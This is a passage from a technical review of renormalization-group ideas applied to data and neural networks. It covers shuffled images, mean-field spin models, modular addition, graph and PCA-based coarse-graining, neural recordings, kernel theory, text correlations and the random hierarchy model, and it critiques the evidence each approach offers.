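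They describe low dependence as necessary and sufficient, but the two thresholds are far apart. With 1,024 inputs and an error tolerance of 0.1 on their scale, accuracy is guaranteed only if the dependence is below about a millionth of ln R, and failure is proved only if it is above ln R. Most real data could fall in between. The theorem is useful here mainly because it explains why local networks need summaries. A block is useful to such a network if a few numbers can represent its contribution to the label.

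Marchand and colleagues also suggest that many deep networks may compute a conditional RG. They point to U-Nets, networks that shrink an image and then enlarge it again, which also combine convolutions, changes of resolution and normalization. This similarity is one of design, so showing that a trained U-Net computes these conditional probabilities would require measuring the network itself.

### One fixed shuffle of the pixels

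Rearranging the pixels of every image in a dataset with the same random shuffle makes the pictures look like noise to a person, but it changes the joint distribution of pixel values only by relabeling the pixels. The original block, buffer and environment still exist, scattered over the grid, and the best summary of the block has the same RSMI. A new shuffle for every image would destroy far more information, leaving little except the overall distribution of pixel values.

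*Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019) reports the effect of a fixed shuffle on MNIST digits. A convolutional network reached 99.5% accuracy on the original images but learned more slowly on the shuffled ones and remained less accurate. A fully connected network, consisting of only the last part of the convolutional one, performed almost identically on both, as one would expect. It outperformed the convolutional network on the shuffled digits throughout training, so the convolutional layers made performance on those digits worse.

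Alexander and colleagues swapped randomly chosen positions in speech recordings. As they made more swaps, the dependence between contiguous blocks and the rest of the input rose, and three kinds of local network became substantially less accurate.

The data can reveal the lost positions. In *Inferring Local Structure from Pairwise Correlations*, Rahman and Nemenman (2023) shuffled the 2,500 pixels of synthetic black-and-white images made of overlapping discs. They calculated the correlation between every two pixels and used t-SNE, a standard visualization algorithm, to place strongly correlated pixels close together. With 40,000 images, the distances in the resulting layout agreed almost perfectly with the true ones. With only 157 images, the correlation between the two sets of distances was still above 0.9. A few strong correlations between neighbours are enough to recover the layout, even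 when noise obscures the weak ones.

Rahman and Nemenman did not have to assume that the data were two-dimensional, because the layouts themselves suggested it. Layouts in one dimension fitted poorly, and those in three or four dimensions depended on the algorithm's settings. The layout from the synthetic images also restored photographs shuffled in the same way, up to a rotation and a change of size.

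A network can learn part of this correction itself. *URLOST* (2023) applies a different fixed shuffle to each patch of small colour photographs and reports that a trainable layer learns to reverse the shuffles. In all these cases, the shuffle removes the labels that a convolutional network relies on but leaves the geometry in the data.

### Every spin coupled to every other

The Curie–Weiss model removes the geometry itself. Each of its N spins interacts equally with all the others:

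P(s) = (1/Z) exp((J/N) Σ sᵢsⱼ),

where the sum runs over all pairs. The model has a phase transition at J = 1. Below that, for large N, every pair of spins has a correlation of about J/((1 − J)N). At half the critical coupling, J = ½, this is 1/N, or 0.0001 for 10,000 spins. Because all the correlations are equal, Rahman and Nemenman's method would have nothing to arrange.

There is no useful buffer either. At J = ½, two halves of a large system share about 0.085 bits. If we leave out a third of the spins as a buffer and divide the rest equally between a block and an environment, the block and the environment share about 0.047 bits. The information falls only because both groups are smaller, and it is the same whichever third we leave out. Because the block and the environment still interact directly, fixing the buffer spins would not make them independent, whereas it would in a chain with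 short-range interactions.

A block is still easy to summarize. It affects the other spins only through the sum of its own spins, so that sum retains all the block's information about them. Adding the block sums gives the system's total however we choose the blocks, so a single averaging layer can do everything that a deep stack of block sums could.

An RG flow of sorts still exists. Summing over one spin in a large system leaves almost the same model, with one spin fewer and

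J′ ≈ J − J(1 − J)/N.

Removing half the spins reduces J from ½ to ⅓, and removing more takes it towards zero, the value for complete disorder. So coarse-graining and flow do not strictly require distance, since the number of spins can serve as the scale. But this flow has no hierarchy of features, with different ones dominating at different scales, because the only collective quantity is the average.

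### Modular addition

Some data have a definite structure whose useful features are not coarse. Addition modulo 113, for example, adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more. As in the parity example, RSMI gives no reason to keep either number when the two are independent, but a network that learns the task must keep both.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer did this. It represented each number x by cos(2πkx/113) and sin(2πkx/113) for five frequencies k. From these it computed, for every possible answer c,

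cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

and added the results for the different frequencies. Each cosine equals 1 at the correct answer, while at wrong answers they tend to cancel.

The frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, from a possible 1 to 56. An RG scheme that removes short waves first would have discarded all five before reaching the lowest frequencies. At frequency 52, adding 1 to a number turns its angle by 166 degrees, so 5 and 6 have nearly opposite representations. Networks that started from other random weights learned other frequencies.

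The five lowest frequencies would have worked much worse than the network's frequencies. If all five cosines have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 with either set. The highest-scoring wrong answer scores 2.6 with the network's frequencies but 4.9 with frequencies 1 to 5, because these low-frequency waves change little between one number and the next.

The usual order of the numbers has no special role in this task. For example, multiplying every number by 14 modulo 113 rearranges the numbers but preserves all the sums, because 14a + 14b = 14(a + b). Since 113 is prime, a suitable multiplication can turn any non-zero frequency into frequency 1. There are 56 such circular orders, all equally good for addition. The symmetry of the problem explains why waves are a natural description, but it gives no way to rank them, whereas in photographs they can be ranked because correlations fall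 with distance.

Low frequencies can matter again when the task changes, even with the same numbers. Suppose the network only has to classify whether a + b, modulo 113, is below 57. Neighbouring sums now usually have the same label, and the k = 1 wave alone accounts for about 81% of the label's variance.

### Hidden, non-spatial and absent geometry

These tests separate three situations often described as having no natural distance. In shuffled images, the geometry is hidden. Correlations between variables still fit a low-dimensional layout, and once someone recovers that layout, blocks, buffers and rescaling work as before. Sensors with unrecorded positions could be a practical example.

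The geometry in modular addition comes from a symmetry rather than from spatial distance. The symmetry gives natural components but doesn't determine which are coarse, and the same is true of a network of relationships in other data. Researchers can rank the components by another measure, such as an eigenvalue or their usefulness for the task, but they then have to show that this ranking behaves like a scale. Words in a sentence have a spatial order, but grammar can also link distant words, so text may need more than one notion of closeness.

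The Curie–Weiss model has no geometry to find, because exchanging any two variables leaves the distribution unchanged. A table can also lack a usable geometry, even though columns such as age, blood pressure and postcode are not interchangeable. No shift turns one column into the next, so a summary designed for one group of columns has no obvious counterpart elsewhere in the table. An information bottleneck can still compress the table for a chosen purpose, but repeating that compression would produce an RG flow only if the successive summaries had a common form that let us compare them.

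## Substitutes for distance: graphs, correlations and spectra

To decide what to group or remove first in data without a usable distance, researchers have tried using the links of a graph, the correlations between variables, the variance of collective modes, and the precision that a given amount of data allows.

### Distance counted in links

RSMI needs a distance only to separate a block from its environment. *Compression theory for inhomogeneous systems* (Gökmen, Biswas and colleagues, 2023) counts that distance in links. A block is a patch of nodes around a centre, and its environment is a shell of nodes further away, with a buffer in between. On an irregular graph, patches have different shapes, so each gets its own encoder, trained on many samples from the same graph. The correlations between the trained encoders' outputs then determine the links of the coarser graph.

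In one test, Gökmen and colleagues used an antiferromagnet, in which linked spins tend to point in opposite directions, on a random graph of about a thousand nodes. The nodes fell into two groups, with links only between the groups. When such a magnet is cold, one group points up and the other down, so a majority vote over a patch carries almost no information. A one-bit summary was enough, and the trained encoder gave positive weights to one group and negative weights to the other without being given the groups. It still found them after the researchers crossed links in up to 7.5% of the graph's four-sided faces, which made a perfect division impossible.

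The main example from Gökmen and colleagues has a non-trivial fixed point. The Ammann–Beenker tiling covers the plane with squares and rhombi in a non-periodic pattern, but joining certain corners gives a larger tiling of the same kind. They placed dimers on the edges, with exactly one dimer touching each corner, and asked whether the dimers share the tiling's self-similarity.

At the corners where eight edges of the larger tiling meet, the best summary had four bits. Only eight of the sixteen possible codes occurred, each with probability 1/8, and each corresponded to one of the eight edges. Three bits also allow eight codes but retained less information. This is likely because each bit records which side of a line through the centre the block's pattern falls on, and three such lines make only six sectors, while four make eight.

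Each summary therefore points along one edge, and Gökmen and colleagues found that it pairs with exactly one of its neighbours. The pairs behave like dimers on the larger tiling. This happened when the edges were 5.8 and 34 times as long as the originals. At the intermediate enlargements of 2.4 and 14, the summaries retained only about half as much information and did not form dimers. The model therefore looks the same only after particular changes of scale, unlike an ordinary critical magnet, which looks the same after any change of scale.

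Gökmen and colleagues state that the method assumes the graph has local structure. A fully connected network lacks this structure because any two units in the same layer are two links apart, through any unit of the next layer. A buffer two links wide would therefore contain the whole layer. Any useful distance between units would have to depend on the strength of the connections.

### Diffusion time

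Villegas, Gili and colleagues (2022), in *Laplacian Renormalization Group for heterogeneous networks*, measure closeness by how quickly something spreads from one node to another. The graph Laplacian L is a matrix with the number of links of each node on its diagonal and −1 for every linked pair. If a quantity such as heat spreads along the links, its distribution after time τ is e^(−τL) times its initial distribution. Each eigenvector of L is a pattern that fades at a rate equal to its eigenvalue λ. On a regular lattice these patterns are waves, and λ is proportional to the square of the wavenumber, so Wilson's RG removes the fastest-fading patterns first.

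One step works as follows:

1. Choose a time τ* and drop every pattern with λ of at least 1/τ*.
2. Merge nodes into as many clusters as there are patterns left, starting with the pairs that exchange most by time τ*.
3. Compute the links between clusters from what remains of L.
4. Multiply the new Laplacian by τ*, so that τ* becomes the unit of time.

Two triangles joined by a single link form a graph with Laplacian eigenvalues 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Setting τ* = 1 removes the last four and leaves two clusters, which are the two triangles. By that time, differences within a triangle have mostly faded to 5% or less of their initial size, while the difference between the triangles is still at 65%.

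Villegas and colleagues found that some networks keep their form under this procedure. In Barabási–Albert networks, which grow by linking each new node preferentially to nodes that already have many links, both the average number of links per node and the distribution of links across nodes stayed the same over several steps. In graphs with purely random links, the average fell at every step and the graph shrank to a single node. The review *Network Renormalization* (2024) gives a criterion for invariance: the number of eigenvalues near λ must follow a power law.

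The fixed point here depends only on the graph, because the procedure doesn't use the states of the nodes. Villegas and colleagues note that the procedure corresponds to renormalizing a field without interactions. If applied to a network's weights, it would summarize the wiring regardless of the data.

Another scheme in the same review, the multiscale model, has an exact fixed point with no distance at all. Give each node i a positive number xᵢ, and let nodes i and j be linked with probability

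1 − e^(−δxᵢxⱼ),

independently of all other pairs, where δ sets the overall density. Now merge nodes 1 and 2, and link the merged node to node 3 if either of them was linked to it. The probability of no link is e^(−δx₁x₃) e^(−δx₂x₃), which equals e^(−δ(x₁+x₂)x₃). The merged node therefore obeys the same formula with x = x₁ + x₂. With gross domestic product as x, the model reproduced several properties of the world trade network from 183 countries down to 50 groups.

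The formula survives any grouping of the nodes, however arbitrary. So, as in the Curie–Weiss model, it can't indicate which grouping to choose.

### A chain of hidden units

In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied a graph Laplacian to a trained network. They studied grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but only much later, and quite suddenly, starts to get unseen examples right. Their networks had one hidden layer of 500 units and learned addition modulo 97.

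Chen and colleagues defined the coupling between two hidden units as the second derivative of the training loss with respect to the units' squared weights. It is large when the units respond to the same inputs and influence the same outputs. They ordered the units along a line by their values in the Fiedler vector, the slowest non-constant eigenvector of the Laplacian. (For the two triangles, this vector is positive on one and negative on the other.) They then merged adjacent units in pairs and added up the couplings between pairs.

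To describe the flow, Chen and colleagues tracked the average strength of the couplings between nearest neighbours, K₁, and between second neighbours, K₂. They measured both before and after one merging step, at 13 moments in training and five strengths of weight decay, the penalty that keeps weights small. A linear fit to these 65 points had eigenvalues of 1.57 and −1.62. Since both exceed 1 in absolute value, they call both directions relevant, and they derive five critical exponents from the two eigenvalues. Direct estimates from the training curves agreed with all five to within 10%.

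The agreement is striking, but several parts of the construction are weak:

- The chain is barely local. The closest 2.5% of pairs had couplings only 2.1 times as strong as the most distant 2.5%. Sorting by the Fiedler vector also tends to put strongly coupled units together in any matrix. Chen and colleagues compared their ordering with a random one, which has to look flat. A stricter control would shuffle the couplings among the pairs and then sort again.
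- If the merged units keep their order, the new K₂ comes from old couplings at distances 3, 4 and 5. Neither of the two quantities that the fit uses as inputs enters it directly, so the fit must rely on how the couplings happen to vary together during training.
- The exponents of an RG flow come from a fixed point. Chen and colleagues took the slope at the moment when test accuracy rises fastest, which they chose from the training curves and not by looking for couplings that merging leaves unchanged.
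- Three of the direct estimates are power laws fitted to the distance from that moment, and each fit covers a range of only about a factor of three. The estimate for the correlation length uses the modulus of the task as the system's size, while the RG calculation measures length in hidden units.

This is nevertheless a rare attempt to group the units of a trained network into blocks and track their couplings. The renormalization flow stays within a single layer, so even a well-supported result would not show that one layer coarse-grains the previous one.

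### Variance in place of wavelength

Distance also enters Wilson's RG through wavelength. Bradde and Bialek (2016), in *PCA meets RG*, replaced wavelength with variance. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds uncorrelated combinations of the variables and ranks them by variance. On a lattice with translation symmetry, these combinations are waves, and long waves usually have the most variance. For data without a lattice, one can still remove the components with the least variance first, then rescale the variables to restore their average variance.

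The question in RG is what happens to the rest of the distribution. Bradde and Bialek start from variables that are nearly Gaussian and add a small term gφ⁴ for each variable φ, which makes the distribution slightly non-Gaussian. Let λ be the inverse of a component's variance, and let Λ be the largest λ that still remains. If the number of components with inverse variance below λ grows as λ^α, they find that removing components changes g according to

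d ln g / d ln Λ = α − 2.

The non-Gaussian term is relevant if α is below 2, because g then grows as Λ falls. If α is above 2, the data become more Gaussian with each step. On a D-dimensional lattice, α equals D/2, which reproduces the standard result that this term is relevant below four dimensions.

The spectrum therefore gives an effective dimension. If the variance of the component at rank r falls as r^(−μ), then α is 1/μ and the effective dimension is 2/μ. Data with μ = 0.8 behave as if they had 2.5 dimensions, and data with μ = 0.4 as if they had 5.

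Bradde and Bialek also averaged over the removed components and found a non-Gaussian fixed point when α is slightly below 2. It corresponds to the Wilson–Fisher fixed point, which describes the critical behaviour of magnets in three dimensions. To do this, they assumed that φᵢ changes slowly with the index i and dropped terms that depend on differences between the variables. This assumption is reasonable on a lattice, where consecutive sites are neighbours. Neurons and table columns have no such order, so the assumption brings back some of the geometry that the method was meant to replace. The rule for whether g is relevant doesn't need this assumption.

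For real data, Bradde and Bialek tracked the fourth moment of each variable, scaled so that it equals 3 for a Gaussian. In recordings of 160 neurons from a retina shown naturalistic films, the median settled well above 3 once about 90% of the components had been removed. They took this as a sign of a non-trivial fixed point. They also applied the method to ten years of share prices. *A physically inspired approach to coarse-graining transcriptomes reveals the dynamics of aging* applies the same projection to gene activity.

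The projection is ordinary PCA. *Coarse-graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons* (2018) points out that RG goes further by tracking how the probability distribution changes from step to step. Someone who keeps the top ten components of a network's activations has coarse-grained them but has not yet looked for this flow in the distribution.

### Pairing the most correlated neurons

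Correlation can also replace Kadanoff's blocks. Neurons in the hippocampus, a brain area involved in navigation and memory, connect across the whole half-millimetre window that a microscope can record, so position is a poor guide to which ones to group. For *Coarse Graining, Fixed Points, and Scaling in a Large Population of Neurons* (2019), Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues recorded 1,485 neurons for 39 minutes while a mouse ran along a virtual track. They added together the activity of the two most correlated neurons, then repeated this with the remaining neurons until all were paired. They then rescaled each sum so that its average when active was 1, and paired the sums in the same way. After k rounds, each variable represents a cluster of K = 2^k neurons.

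Three quantities changed as powers of the cluster size:

| Quantity | Dependence | Measured exponent | Identical, independent neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(probability that the whole cluster is silent) | K^β | 0.87 ± 0.03 | 1 |
| Variance of the cluster's principal components | (K/rank)^μ | 0.71 ± 0.15 | 0 |
| Time over which activity stays correlated | K^z | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0 |

The distribution of activity also approached a fixed shape that was not Gaussian. By Bradde and Bialek's rule, μ = 0.71 gives an effective dimension of about 2.8, below the limit of four, so non-Gaussian terms should persist. But the evidence for some of the power laws is limited. The spectrum followed its power law over little more than a factor of ten in rank, and with an exponent of 0.11, the correlation time grows only 1.7-fold between single neurons and clusters of 128.

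Meshulam and colleagues repeated the experiment in two more mice and obtained the same exponents within the error bars. They saw no scaling in several kinds of simulated network, or after breaking the correlations between the neurons. They concluded that a non-trivial fixed point describes the recorded neurons' collective behaviour.

### The objection from shared inputs

In 2021 Mia Morrell, Audrey Sederberg and Ilya Nemenman showed that the same scaling can appear without any interaction between neurons. Their simulated neurons were correlated only because they all responded to the same few slowly varying inputs. Coarse-graining the simulated data reproduced the scaling seen in the mice without careful tuning of the parameters. They concluded that similar scaling should arise in any system, biological or not, whose variables respond to hidden, changing inputs.

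A shared input can lower the exponent of the first power law in the table. Suppose each neuron is silent with probability 0.99 half of the time and 0.9 the other half, and that all neurons switch between these states together. For one neuron, −ln(probability of silence) is 0.057. For sixteen it is 0.66, which is 12 times as large instead of 16, and corresponds to an exponent of 0.88. One two-state input doesn't give a clean power law over larger clusters, but several continuously varying inputs come much closer.

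Meshulam and colleagues had already tested one shared input, the mouse's position. Many hippocampal neurons are place cells, which fire only at particular locations. Simulated cells that fired independently at the observed rates for each location did not show the scaling. Position alone therefore can't explain the scaling, but inputs that nobody recorded still might. Morrell and colleagues' model predicts that most of the neurons, including place cells, respond to something besides location, and testing this could help to determine whether such inputs are the explanation.

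Activity data alone can't always separate shared inputs from interactions. In the Curie–Weiss model, the probability of a configuration depends only on the square of the total spin M, and

exp(JM²/2N) ∝ ∫ exp(−Nh²/2J + hM) dh.

For any fixed h, the right-hand side describes spins that don't interact and are all subject to the same field h. A model in which every spin interacts with every other is therefore also a model of spins that are independent apart from one shared random input. The two explanations of the neural data differ in how much tuning they need, because interactions produce power laws only near a critical point, while Morrell and colleagues' inputs produce them over a range of settings.

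The objection is more serious for artificial networks than for the brain. The units in a plain feedforward layer do not interact, because the network computes each one from the layer below without using the others. Every correlation between them comes from shared inputs. If someone paired the hidden units of an image classifier by correlation and found these exponents, the most likely explanation would be that all the units respond to the same images. A useful control would be a set of simulated units that respond independently to a few properties of the image, such as its brightness.

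### Patterns that a network cannot yet learn

For very wide networks, theorists can rank modes by how easily the network learns them. They use the kernel for the output of the untrained network. Each eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern over the whole range of inputs, and its eigenvalue λₖ measures how strongly random networks express that pattern. In the simplest theory of training, where the output keeps its Gaussian statistics, a network trained on P examples reproduces a fraction

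λₖ / (λₖ + κ/P)

of pattern k in the target function, where κ is the level of noise in training. (This form holds when κ is fairly large.)

If λₖ = 1/k², κ = 0.1 and P = 1,000, the network learns 99% of the tenth pattern, half of the hundredth and 1% of the thousandth. The range of patterns it can learn depends on the amount of data.

In 2024 Jessica Howard, Ro Jefferson, Anindita Maiti and Zohar Ringel applied Wilson's procedure to this problem by integrating out the patterns that are too weak to learn from the available data. A removed pattern still adds unpredictable variation to the output, so in the simplest case it acts as extra noise and raises κ by λₖ. In the example, removing every pattern beyond the hundredth raises κ from 0.10 to about 0.11. The procedure doesn't rescale what remains, so it has no fixed point in the usual sense.

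Gorka Peraza Coppola, Moritz Helias and Zohar Ringel add that step in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*. They assume that the eigenvalues fall as k^(−1−α), which is roughly true of many real datasets (this α is not Bradde and Bialek's). After removing the weakest patterns, they stretch the numbering of the rest to fill the original range. If half remain, pattern 50 becomes pattern 100. Because the spectrum is a power law, the problem then has the same form as the original, but P/κ is 2^(1+α) times as large. For α = 1, halving the number of patterns is therefore equivalent to quadrupling the data. They suggest that this could help engineers transfer training settings from small experiments to large ones, since a system with little data and one with a lot can lie on the same flow.

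The same assumptions give a scaling law. The boundary between learned and unlearned patterns is at k = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α)). If the squared strength of pattern k in the target falls as k^(−1−β), the patterns beyond the boundary contribute an error proportional to P^(−β/(1+α)). With α = β = 1, this error halves each time the amount of data P quadruples.

Real networks have finite width, and many use other loss functions, which makes their outputs non-Gaussian. Coppola and colleagues represent these effects with a small term proportional to the fourth power of the network's error. On a lattice, the corresponding term acts at one point at a time, but here it is approximately the square of the total squared error over all patterns, so each pattern affects all the others, much as each spin does in the Curie–Weiss model. For this reason, and because the patterns are discrete, a perturbation no longer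 has a well-defined scaling dimension. Coppola and colleagues instead use what they call a scaling interval, which still lets them classify perturbations as relevant or irrelevant.

The fixed point in this theory is Gaussian. For the class of networks studied, the non-Gaussian term matters less as the amount of data grows, so networks with different non-Gaussian terms end up with the same scaling law. This is a form of universality in trained networks, but the fixed point has no interactions. The theory also assumes that training is only weakly non-linear, which leaves out most of the ways a network's features change as it learns.

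None of these steps corresponds to a layer. The kernel describes the network from input to output, and depth matters only through its effect on the kernel. A network with one hidden layer and a network with fifty each have a single kernel, and the flow can remove a hundred patterns from either. The flow discards detail in the function that the network learns, but an individual hidden layer may still contain that detail.

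The ranking may also differ from other reasonable ones. Greenspan and colleagues list several candidate scales for a language model, including context length and the eigenvalues of a kernel, and caution that they may not coincide. For example, a speaker's identity may stay the same for pages of text yet have little effect on the model's output, which would make it coarse by the first measure and fine by the second.

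### Parameters that the data cannot distinguish

Bayesian renormalization, which David Berman, Marc Klinger and Alexander Stapleton proposed in 2023, orders models by how hard they are to tell apart. It uses the Fisher information, this time with respect to a model's parameters instead of its hidden vectors. If the Fisher information about a parameter is F per observation, n observations determine that parameter to within about 1/√(nF).

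Suppose a model predicts y as θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ plus noise of variance 1, where x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean zero. If x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ has variance 0.01, the Fisher information per observation is 1 for θ₁ and 0.01 for θ₂. With 10,000 observations, one can determine θ₁ to within 0.01 and θ₂ to within 0.1. With 100 observations, the uncertainties grow to 0.1 and 1, so one can no longer tell apart two models whose θ₂ differs by 0.5, and a simpler model without a precise θ₂ does just as well. Coarse-graining here means reducing the number of observations and dropping the distinctions that can no longer be detected, which is the reverse of learning from more data.

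In physics, finer distinctions usually require experiments at higher energies, so Berman and colleagues' scale can match the usual energy scale. Their scheme needs no lattice and applies to any model with parameters, including a trained network. However, Coppola and colleagues note that the work connecting RG with Bayesian inference has no rescaling step, so it has no fixed point.

Neural networks pose a further problem, because the size of the Fisher information depends on how one writes the parameters. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. But the Fisher information about each incoming weight falls by a factor of 100, and that about each outgoing weight rises by the same factor. Removing the individual weights with the lowest Fisher information may therefore mean choosing them by an arbitrary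 feature of how training scaled the weights.

### Compressing a table

In *Neural Network Implementation of the Renormalization Group for Fault Diagnosis*, Nikulchev and Ilin (2026) let the network learn what to group. They use 10,000 records from an industrial dataset, each with five measurements: air temperature, process temperature, rotational speed, torque and tool wear. The task is to identify the 3.4% of records in which the machine failed. Their network, RGNet, compresses the five numbers to four and then to three, using layers trained on the failure labels. A classifier receives all three versions together, twelve numbers in total.

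This is coarse-graining only in the broad sense that each stage has fewer variables than the last. Each new variable can depend on all the previous ones, so there are no blocks. There are also no couplings to follow, and a fixed point isn't defined because each step has its own weights and widths. Nikulchev and Ilin use the term "RG-flow" for the compressed vector.

They prove a lemma that the classes remain distinguishable after compression. The lemma assumes that each layer maps normal records and failures into separate sets, and that those sets are still a positive distance apart after the last layer, so it largely assumes its conclusion. Their own experiment violates these assumptions, because some failures had exactly the same three-number summary as normal records. The classifier could recognize those failures only because it also received the less compressed versions. An RG step that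 kept what mattered for the task would not need to pass the original variables along.

The results don't show a benefit from compression either:

| Method | Failures found | Alarms that were correct | Average precision over all thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGNet | 93% | 26% | 0.67 |
| RGNet, stricter threshold | 59% | 68% | 0.67 |
| XGBoost | 75% | 68% | 0.80 |
| LightGBM | 76% | 64% | 0.81 |
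| Ordinary neural network | 59% | 80% | 0.79 |

XGBoost and LightGBM combine many small decision trees and are standard methods for tabular data. At its usual threshold, RGNet found about 12 more of the 68 failures in the test set than XGBoost did, but it raised 181 false alarms, compared with about 24 for XGBoost. Nikulchev and Ilin attribute the extra detections to coarse-graining. But a lower alarm threshold increases detections for any method, and measured over all thresholds, RGNet did worst of the methods in the table. The ordinary network's hidden layers also narrow, from 64 units to 32 to 16, so if reducing the number of variables were enough to make a network a renormalization group, the ordinary network would be one too.

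## Text and other data built from a hierarchy

The number of words between two positions in a text is a poor guide to how closely the words there are related. In "The keys that I left on the kitchen table are missing", the verb "are" agrees with "keys", eight words back, not with "table", the word just before it. Most attempts to apply RG ideas to text therefore replace the sequence of words with a tree, in which words form phrases and phrases form sentences.

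### How correlations fall along a text

Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, compared two ways of generating a sequence of symbols. In a Markov chain, each symbol depends only on the one before it. They proved that the mutual information between symbols r places apart then normally falls exponentially, as |λ|^(2r), where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities. The Ising chain is an example, with λ = tanh K. Letting each symbol depend on more of its predecessors can preserve information over longer distances, but the table of probabilities becomes impractically large. With four symbols and a memory of 1,000 places, it would need about 10^602 entries.

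The other method grows a tree. It starts with one symbol, replaces it with q new symbols whose probabilities depend on it, and repeats this for every new symbol. This is a simple context-free grammar, in which the rules for expanding a symbol ignore its surroundings. Two symbols r places apart in the final sequence typically have a common ancestor about log_q r levels up, so the path between them through the tree has about 2 log_q r links. The information the two symbols share still falls exponentially with the length of that path, but the length grows only as the logarithm of r, so the information falls as a power law in r.

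Suppose that every link is an Ising coupling with K = 1, so that linked symbols have a correlation of 0.76. In a chain, symbols 64 places apart have a correlation of about 3 in 100 million. In a tree with q = 2, symbols that far apart often have their common ancestor seven levels up, so 14 links separate them and their correlation is 0.022. Doubling the distance in the tree adds one level, or two links, which multiplies the correlation by 0.58 at any distance.

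Lin and Tegmark measured the mutual information between characters in English and French text, notes in a Bach partita and bases in a human chromosome. In each case, it fell roughly as a power law with distance. The mutual information between spins along a line through a critical two-dimensional Ising model also follows a power law, falling as r^(−1/2) at distance r. Lin and Tegmark also trained a recurrent network on Wikipedia and measured the text it generated. The mutual information in that text fell with a similar slope, but was much lower at long distances than in real text.

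### Power laws without a critical point

A power law is weak evidence for a critical fixed point, even though such a point would produce one, because the tree above gives a power law at every coupling. The information falls as r^(−1.6) for K = 1 and as r^(−4.5) for K = 0.5. Unlike a magnet, the tree needs no tuning to a critical temperature, and its exponent depends directly on the strength of the links.

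Correlations with only a few length scales can also look like a power law. Suppose the correlation in a text is the sum of three exponentials with lengths of 3, 30 and 300 words and weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, perhaps from phrases, paragraphs and topics. The correlation falls by a factor of 10 between 3 and 30 words and by a factor of 12 between 30 and 300, which would be hard to tell from a power law in noisy data. Lin and Tegmark note that poems in their French sample and markup in their Wikipedia sample seem to supply much of the long-range information.

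Their explanation also fails inside sentences, at least for grammar. In *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures*, Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) tested its assumptions on parse trees, which record how the words of a sentence group into phrases. The trees came mainly from about a million *Wall Street Journal* sentences.

- Information between grammatical categories fell as a power of the distance through the tree, where the argument needs an exponential.
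- The average number of words between two positions grew as the 0.72 power of their distance through the tree. In a balanced tree, it would grow exponentially. English sentences branch mostly to the right, so their trees look more like ladders.
- In a context-free grammar, knowing that two phrases are both noun phrases makes their contents independent. In the real trees the contents remained dependent, even far apart.

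Wikipedia and a collection of parsed Japanese text gave similar results, although Japanese sentences branch mostly to the left. Nakaishi and colleagues leave open whether the tree argument works for whole texts, where paragraphs and chapters form the hierarchy, because no collection of annotated discourse is large enough to test it.

One can use RG ideas for language without claiming criticality. *Language Design as Information Renormalization* (2017) treats combining words into phrases as coarse-graining and explicitly does not assume fixed points or critical exponents.

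### The random hierarchy model

Replacing each group of siblings with its parent would be a natural way to coarse-grain data from Lin and Tegmark's grammar, but the siblings generally don't determine the parent. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, a grammar in which siblings do determine their parent.

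The model generates an input from its class label. Each class can expand into any of m different groups of s symbols. Each of those symbols can then expand into any of m groups of s symbols from the next vocabulary down, and so on for L levels. The m groups that stand for the same symbol are called synonyms. The rules are random, except that no group can stand for two different symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can work back level by level from an input to its class without ambiguity.

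One example has eight classes, v = 8 symbols in each vocabulary, m = 4 rules per symbol, s = 2 symbols produced by each rule and L = 3 levels of rules. At each level, 32 of the 64 possible pairs are grammatical, four for each parent. An input has 2³ = 8 symbols. Generating it takes seven rule choices, one at the top, two at the next level and four at the bottom, so there are 8 × 4⁷ = 131,072 possible inputs.

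Instead of memorizing all of these, a learner could identify synonyms by counting how often each of the 32 grammatical pairs appears with each class at two neighbouring positions with a common parent. The class can influence the pair only through the parent, so synonyms have the same class frequencies, apart from sampling error. Pairs with different parents almost always have different frequencies. The learner can then group the synonyms, replace every pair with a parent symbol and repeat the process on an input half as long.

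This works once the differences between parents exceed the sampling error. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate the relative size of the differences as (m^L/mv)^(−1/2), which here is 0.71. With P training examples and n classes, the relative sampling error is (P/nmv)^(−1/2). The two are equal at

P = n m^L = 8 × 4³ = 512,

or 0.4% of the possible inputs. The formula is exact only for large m, so 512 is an order of magnitude. The way it grows with depth matters more. A fourth level raises the requirement to about 2,000 examples, while the number of possible inputs rises to 8.6 billion.

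### What each layer keeps

If all inputs are equally likely, an ideal reader of this grammar starts with 17 bits and discards 2 bits for every pair it replaces, because those bits specify which of four synonyms the pair is.

| Stage | Symbols | Bits kept | Bits discarded in reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 8 | 17 | – |
| After one level | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| After two levels | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Class | 1 | 3 | 2 |

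The discarded bits don't help predict the class or any other part of the input, because both depend on the pair only through its parent. The parent therefore meets Lenggenhager and colleagues' condition of full retention. Each step produces another random hierarchy model with one level fewer.

In hierarchical data, how closely two symbols are related depends on the tree level at which their branches meet rather than on their distance in the sequence. The fourth and fifth symbols are neighbours in the sequence but are related only through the class, so a block containing both would be a poor choice. A buffer would also have to be made of branches of the tree rather than a stretch of the sequence.

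The label can be more informative about the parent than the environment is. With m = 8 instead of 4, all 64 pairs are grammatical and every sequence of eight symbols is equally likely. Different parts of the input are then independent, so RSMI is zero everywhere, as in the parity task, and only the label shows which pairs are synonyms.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested whether trained networks ignore synonyms. They replaced every group at one level with a random synonym and measured how much a layer's output changed, relative to the difference between its outputs for two unrelated inputs. In convolutional networks with L + 1 layers, exchanging the lowest-level synonyms had little effect from the second layer on, exchanging those one level up had little effect from the third layer on, and so on. A layer's output may still contain small traces of the synonyms.

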